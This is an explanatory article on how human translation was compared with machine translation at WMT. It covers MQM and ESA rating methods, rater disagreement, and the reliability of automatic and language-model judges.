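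The raters differed considerably in severity. From Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, a larger difference than that between Human-B and VolcTrans. From English to German, the averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45. Severity cannot explain the human lead, because each rater marked all ten translations of a document. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because professional translators may recognise machine output and look harder for its faults, although having to point to a specific error should limit this.

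The choice of weights is also questionable. Freitag and colleagues tried several and settled on 5, 1 and 0.1, partly because the resulting ranking was fairly stable and partly because it matched the professional SQM ranking. The agreement between the two methods is therefore partly a result of how the weights were chosen. The ranking was also stable only in a relative sense. When they drew new test sets at random from the same segments, the complete ranking of ten stayed the same in only 39% of cases for German and 28% for English.

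The human lead does not depend on those weights. From English to German, all three human translations beat every machine on major errors alone and on minor errors alone. From Chinese to English, Human-B had the worst minor-error score of the ten translations, at 0.82 against 0.79 for VolcTrans, but it had far fewer major errors. If major and minor errors each counted for one point, Human-B would score about 1.38 and VolcTrans about 1.64. VolcTrans would do better only if a major error counted for much less than a minor one.

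The averages hide large differences between documents. From English to German, the human translations scored around 1 on nearly every document, while the machines came very close to that on some and did much worse on others. The machines tended to do worse on the same documents, so a test set with more of the easy ones could have produced a result near parity. From Chinese to English, the human scores varied between documents much as the machines' did.

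Two language directions, both in news, are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In the preprint, Freitag and colleagues wrote that machine translation "is still far from human parity". In the published version, they wrote only that professional human translations still outperform machine translations, which is closer to what they tested. The result is specific to systems from 2020. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, describe standard translation tests as approaching saturation, while human ratings remain hard to reproduce.

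### Automatic metrics and the number of ratings needed

If WMT's ratings were unreliable, they were also a poor standard for judging automatic metrics. Freitag and colleagues checked how well the metrics entered at WMT 2020 reproduced the MQM ranking of the machine translation systems. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and ranges from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

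Almost all the metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's human ratings did. The metrics' agreement with MQM averaged 0.637 for English to German and 0.443 for Chinese to English. For WMT's ratings of the same systems, agreement calculated from the published scores was about 0.33 and 0.29. These figures are based on seven systems for English to German and eight for Chinese to English, and the metrics' average for Chinese to English was not statistically significant.

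The metrics were fairly good at ranking machine translation systems, but this does not mean that a metric could settle a claim of parity. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the ranking, the metrics' average agreement with MQM dropped to 0.123 and 0.159, and the metrics largely failed to score the better human translations higher than the machine translations.

Because professional ratings are expensive, Freitag and colleagues used simulations in the preprint to estimate how few would be enough. To reach an expected tau of 0.9 with the full MQM ranking, they needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the machines' scores were closer together. For a fixed number of ratings, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents was more accurate than rating longer passages from fewer documents. At three sentences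 per document, those totals would require 317 documents for English to German and 1,240 for Chinese to English, but the 2020 test sets had 130 and 155. Fewer ratings would probably be enough to separate only human from machine translation, since that gap was wider than most of the gaps between machines.

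## Evaluations with expert raters since 2021

Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score of 44 entries at WMT 2026, but their lead over the best machines was small, and one way of averaging left hardly any lead. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) calculated these averages in *In the Blind* from ratings that the organisers released for 16 language pairs. Raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Translations that people made by correcting machine output, or post-editing, came either eighth or second. This pooled table is not WMT's official ranking.

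The post-edited translations have two ranks because scores can be averaged over segments or over documents. Raters scored each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could have as many as 37. If a system scores 60 on one spoken document and 90 on each of the 25 segments of a software document, its average is 88.8 over segments but 75 over documents. The organisers did not specify in their release which average is official.

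First place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only six of the 16 pairs had a human translation, so the human and machine averages come from different texts. Kanojia and colleagues compared entries on identical texts, but only with their own entry, PseudoRef, which chose one translation per document from the output of seven language models. The table shows how many points other entries beat PseudoRef by. The second row is a weighted average of the figures published for each pair.

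| Entry | Lead over PseudoRef, by segment | Lead over PseudoRef, by document |
|---|---|---|
| Six strong machines, average over all 16 pairs | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| The same machines in the six pairs with human translations | about 5.3 | about 8.8 |
| Human, from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Human, post-edited | 5.8 | 12.7 |

Human translators and the strong systems scored about the same by segment, but the human translators scored roughly 2.5 to 4 points higher by document. A different mix of languages within the six pairs could account for some of that gap.

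The errors also differed in severity. Raters marked more errors per segment in the translations from scratch than in the post-edited ones (1.22 against 0.81), but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). One of the human translations from Chinese in 2020 also had many small errors and few serious ones.

The machine translation systems were current in mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) later tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on WMT 2026 texts. But automatic judges did the scoring, and no human translation was included for comparison.

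### How WMT moved away from crowd ratings

The metrics task, a companion competition for automatic metrics, was the first part of WMT to change. In 2021 its organisers, who included Freitag, commissioned their own MQM ratings from professional translators for English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, and graded the metrics against those. The change followed directly from the finding by Freitag's team that WMT's own ratings were a poor standard for judging metrics.

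The main translation task changed more slowly. In 2022 it still used reference-based direct assessment for some language pairs. For others it used a hybrid called DA+SQM, in which raters score on a slider from 0 to 100 that is marked at fixed points with descriptions from the SQM scale. By 2023 professional annotators rated every translation against the source text, which removed two of the suspected causes of the 2019 parity results, crowd workers and reference bias. In 2024 the task adopted ESA.

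The metrics task's switch to MQM and the SQM descriptions on the slider both go back to Freitag and colleagues. ESA does only in part. It borrows its error marking from MQM, but WMT needed a new method mainly because MQM was too slow and expensive to use throughout a competition with dozens of systems in many languages, and because experts who can apply its categories are hard to find for smaller languages.

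### ESA, step by step

An ESA rater sees the source and the translation in the context of the document. The rater then works through each segment in two stages:

1. Highlight every error in the translation and label it minor or major, without naming its type. A special marker stands for something the translator left out.
2. Give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. Zero means that almost no meaning survives, 66 that most of it does with few grammar mistakes, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect.

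For the mistranslation in which a company creates 40 jobs instead of cutting them, an MQM rater classifies the error and a formula deducts five points. An ESA rater highlights "creates" as a major error and then decides how much it spoils the segment, perhaps giving it 50. The highlights are meant to make the rater look closely before choosing a score, but they do not determine it.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA in *Error Span Annotation* and compared it with MQM and direct assessment, using English-to-German output from 12 machine systems and one human translation from WMT 2023. ESA was faster and cheaper than MQM, gave results of the same quality and did not need raters with MQM expertise. The test was narrow because it covered only one language pair, while WMT now uses ESA for many, including some with few qualified raters.

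The saving comes with a loss of detail. Raters at WMT 2026 marked 561,481 errors and recorded how serious each one was, but not whether it was a mistranslation, an omission or a clumsy phrase. With MQM, Freitag and colleagues could trace most of the human lead in 2020 to mistranslations, which ESA data would not allow. The loss probably matters less for ranking translations, since professionals ranked human translations above machine translations in 2020 even with plain SQM scores.

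In 2026 WMT planned another change, to a contrastive form of the method, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes in its subtitle as "human evaluation of multiple translations at once". Toral's evaluators had also seen competing translations side by side, but they ranked them rather than marking errors.

### Harder texts and weaker human scores in 2024 and 2025

The main task at WMT 2024 covered 11 language pairs, and professional annotators rated the translations using ESA. The metrics task separately collected MQM ratings for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. The organisers subtitled their findings "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" (LLM stands for large language model).

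In 2025 raters evaluated 15 of the 30 language pairs, using MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese and ESA for the rest. According to Localazy, a translation software company that summarised the results, the human translations reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top performer in 14 pairs, and in ten of those it was equal to or better than the human translation.

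If that summary is right, at least one machine ranked in a higher cluster than the human translation in nine language pairs. Under the definition used for the 2019 English-German claim, that would count as super-human performance in all nine. This time the raters were professionals and judged against the source, so the standard objections to the 2019 result are not enough to dismiss this one.

The quality of the human translations is still in question. Tom Kocmi, who leads the organisers, told SlatorPod, a language-industry podcast, that the translators had struggled with fatigue and time pressure, and that the rules did not allow them to post-edit. A translator who loses to a system under those conditions might win with another day and a colleague to check the draft. This explanation is fair, but it makes parity harder to confirm or refute, because almost any human loss could be attributed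 to the translator's working conditions.

For 2026, WMT rewrote the translators' brief and encouraged post-editing, but it is unclear whether this helped. By segment average, six competing systems beat the post-edited translations, and none beat the translations written from scratch. Post-editors can correct only the errors they notice, and fluent mistranslations are easy to miss. However, the two sets of human translations covered different texts, so the ranking alone does not show which method is better. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues examined had no human translation of either kind, so no claim about parity is possible for those pairs.

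The other large change in 2025 was that the texts were harder, because ratings on easy texts can't separate good systems from each other or from a human translator. The organisers subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The test included literary text, social-media posts and speech transcripts with recognition errors, and an algorithm picked out passages likely to be difficult.

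Even then, the best translations for some language pairs scored close to the maximum. Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that raters had scored highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT 2025. These translations averaged 98.9 for English to Chinese and 98.7 for Czech to German, but only 83.4 for English to Icelandic. The averages overstate quality somewhat, because picking the highest of many scores also favors the most generous raters, but the difference between languages is still large.

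If the algorithm selects passages because they are difficult for machines, a comparison with human translators will understate how well machines do on ordinary text. WMT tests are now better for finding where translation fails than for estimating how often a typical reader would notice a difference between machine and human translation.

Human translators may still do better than machines in smaller languages and specialised subjects. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), raters scored human and language-model translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, which is spoken in East Timor. Both sets were rated highly, but the human translations were significantly better on medical accuracy and fluency.

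### Disagreement between raters

Expert raters often disagree substantially. The Tencent team asked ten professional annotators who had specialised in English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points, far larger than the gaps between leading systems at WMT. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) gives some reasons for such disagreement: evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, and judging translations is highly subjective.

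Even large differences in strictness between raters cancel out in the average when each rater scores every system, but they distort the comparison when different raters score different systems. Kanojia and colleagues checked for this in the 2026 data. The human translation led PseudoRef by 6.4 points where the same annotator had scored both from scratch and by 5.3 points where different annotators had, so differences in leniency do not explain the lead.

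Repeating an evaluation may still produce a different ranking. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 MQM annotations of segments in two language pairs to estimate how often two runs of the same evaluation would rank the systems the same way, and which designs made agreement more likely. They recommend giving all translations of a text to the same rater, spreading the work evenly between raters and standardizing the scores. With a fixed budget, rating more texts once is better than rating fewer texts several times.

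Freitag and colleagues had followed the first piece of advice in 2021, and contrastive ESA builds it into the rating interface. Freitag and colleagues used three raters per segment, which goes against the advice on single ratings. Several ratings per segment help to measure the quality of that particular segment, but a wider range of texts is more useful for ranking whole systems.

None of this makes a real one-point difference between two systems easy to detect, but it does mean that the objection applies more to the near-tie of 2026 than to the human lead of 2020. The 2020 lead was wide enough to hold under different weights and with strict or lenient raters, whereas a second run might reverse the 2026 result.

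### Automatic judges as good as the raters?

A more radical criticism is that expert raters no longer judge translations better than programs do. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) measured how well the scores of human raters and automatic metrics agreed with a standard set of human ratings, treating the raters as entrants in WMT's metrics task. The best metrics often ranked level with or above the human raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* similarly reports that on some tasks, language models' agreement with people is indistinguishable from people's agreement with each other.

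Proietti and colleagues caution against reading this as proof that metrics evaluate translations as well as people do. Their test measures agreement with one set of ratings, which contains errors and reflects the raters' habits. Developers train many metrics on earlier ratings of the same kind, so a metric can learn those habits, while a careful translator who departs from them scores lower. The result may therefore reflect the limits of the ratings as much as the quality of the metrics. Once metrics match the ratings as closely as people do, a better metric might not score any higher.

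Such comparisons can easily mislead, as the Tencent team's figures show. Their automatic judge, TransRubric, uses language models to list a translation's errors and then score it. Over ten runs, its scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.31 points, against 15.57 for the ten annotators, and the team calls the judge "far more consistent than human judgments". But the annotators' figure reflects differences between ten people, while TransRubric's reflects only variation between runs of the same judge. A low deviation also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a program that always gave the same wrong score would have a deviation of zero.

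The second test is more informative. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard. Given two translations of the same text, TransRubric picked the one that the standard favoured in 59.9% of cases, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the standard came from their own scores. Guessing would be right about half the time if there were no ties, so neither TransRubric nor the annotators did well in absolute terms.

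Language-model judges may also favour certain kinds of translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used one to rank the 2026 entries before they had access to the human ratings. Post-edited human translations came first or second in all six pairs where they appeared. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 and never placed higher than eighth. The team suggested that the translations from scratch might be less polished, or that the judge might penalise departures from the source's structure.

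The second explanation is more likely, because human raters scored the translations from scratch highest in the pooled table. Freitag and colleagues had suspected that crowd workers also prefer literal wording. If language-model judges share this preference, they will underrate human translations that are good because they are less literal.

A language model used as a judge might also rate its own translations too highly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is one of the two models that produce the TransRubric scores in *Hy-MT3*, and in its slower "thinking" mode it has the highest average of the systems tested, 94.09. With a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first and DeepSeek fourth. The change in ranking could have other causes, but this concern would not arise with human raters.

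Older metrics make more obvious mistakes. When Kanojia and colleagues used two of them to choose the best candidate for each document, about 145 of the 3,277 choices were in the wrong language, often fluent Russian when the task was to translate into Kazakh. The team fixed that problem and then relied on Google's MetricX, which still overrated TranslateGemma, a model built for translation. TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of the seven candidate models, but human raters gave its translations in PseudoRef an average of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

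Automatic metrics tend to be least reliable when comparing translations that are all fairly good, which is the comparison a parity claim requires. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists mark errors in language-model translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. Seven automatic metrics agreed moderately with the specialists on texts where quality varied widely, but none could distinguish between the high-quality translations.

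WMT's organisers also have reason to keep human raters because some systems generate many candidate translations and submit the one that a metric scores highest, which raises the metric's score whether or not the translation is better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), an automatic ranking, therefore carried a warning that the human evaluation would supersede it. In 2026 the organisers decided not to publish a preliminary ranking.

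### Literary merit and error counts

A translation can be free of errors and still be dull. MQM has a category for style, but raters use it only to deduct points. A translator therefore gets no credit for finding the right rhythm for a sentence, and may lose a point if the rater thinks the wording strays too far from the source.

In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025) compared published human translations of literature with the best language models' versions. Students preferred the human translation in about 42% of cases when they marked errors with MQM, and in about 82% when they picked the best and worst of several translations. Professional translators who gave SQM scores preferred the human translation in about 94% of cases.

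The MQM figure comes from students, so it does not show that professionals using MQM would have missed the difference. Defenders of error marking can also point out that it was designed for text such as news and manuals, where accuracy matters more than rhythm. ESA partly meets the objection, since its final score is the rater's own judgement and can take style into account. Even so, a rater who has just spent several minutes looking for mistakes may be less likely to notice good writing.
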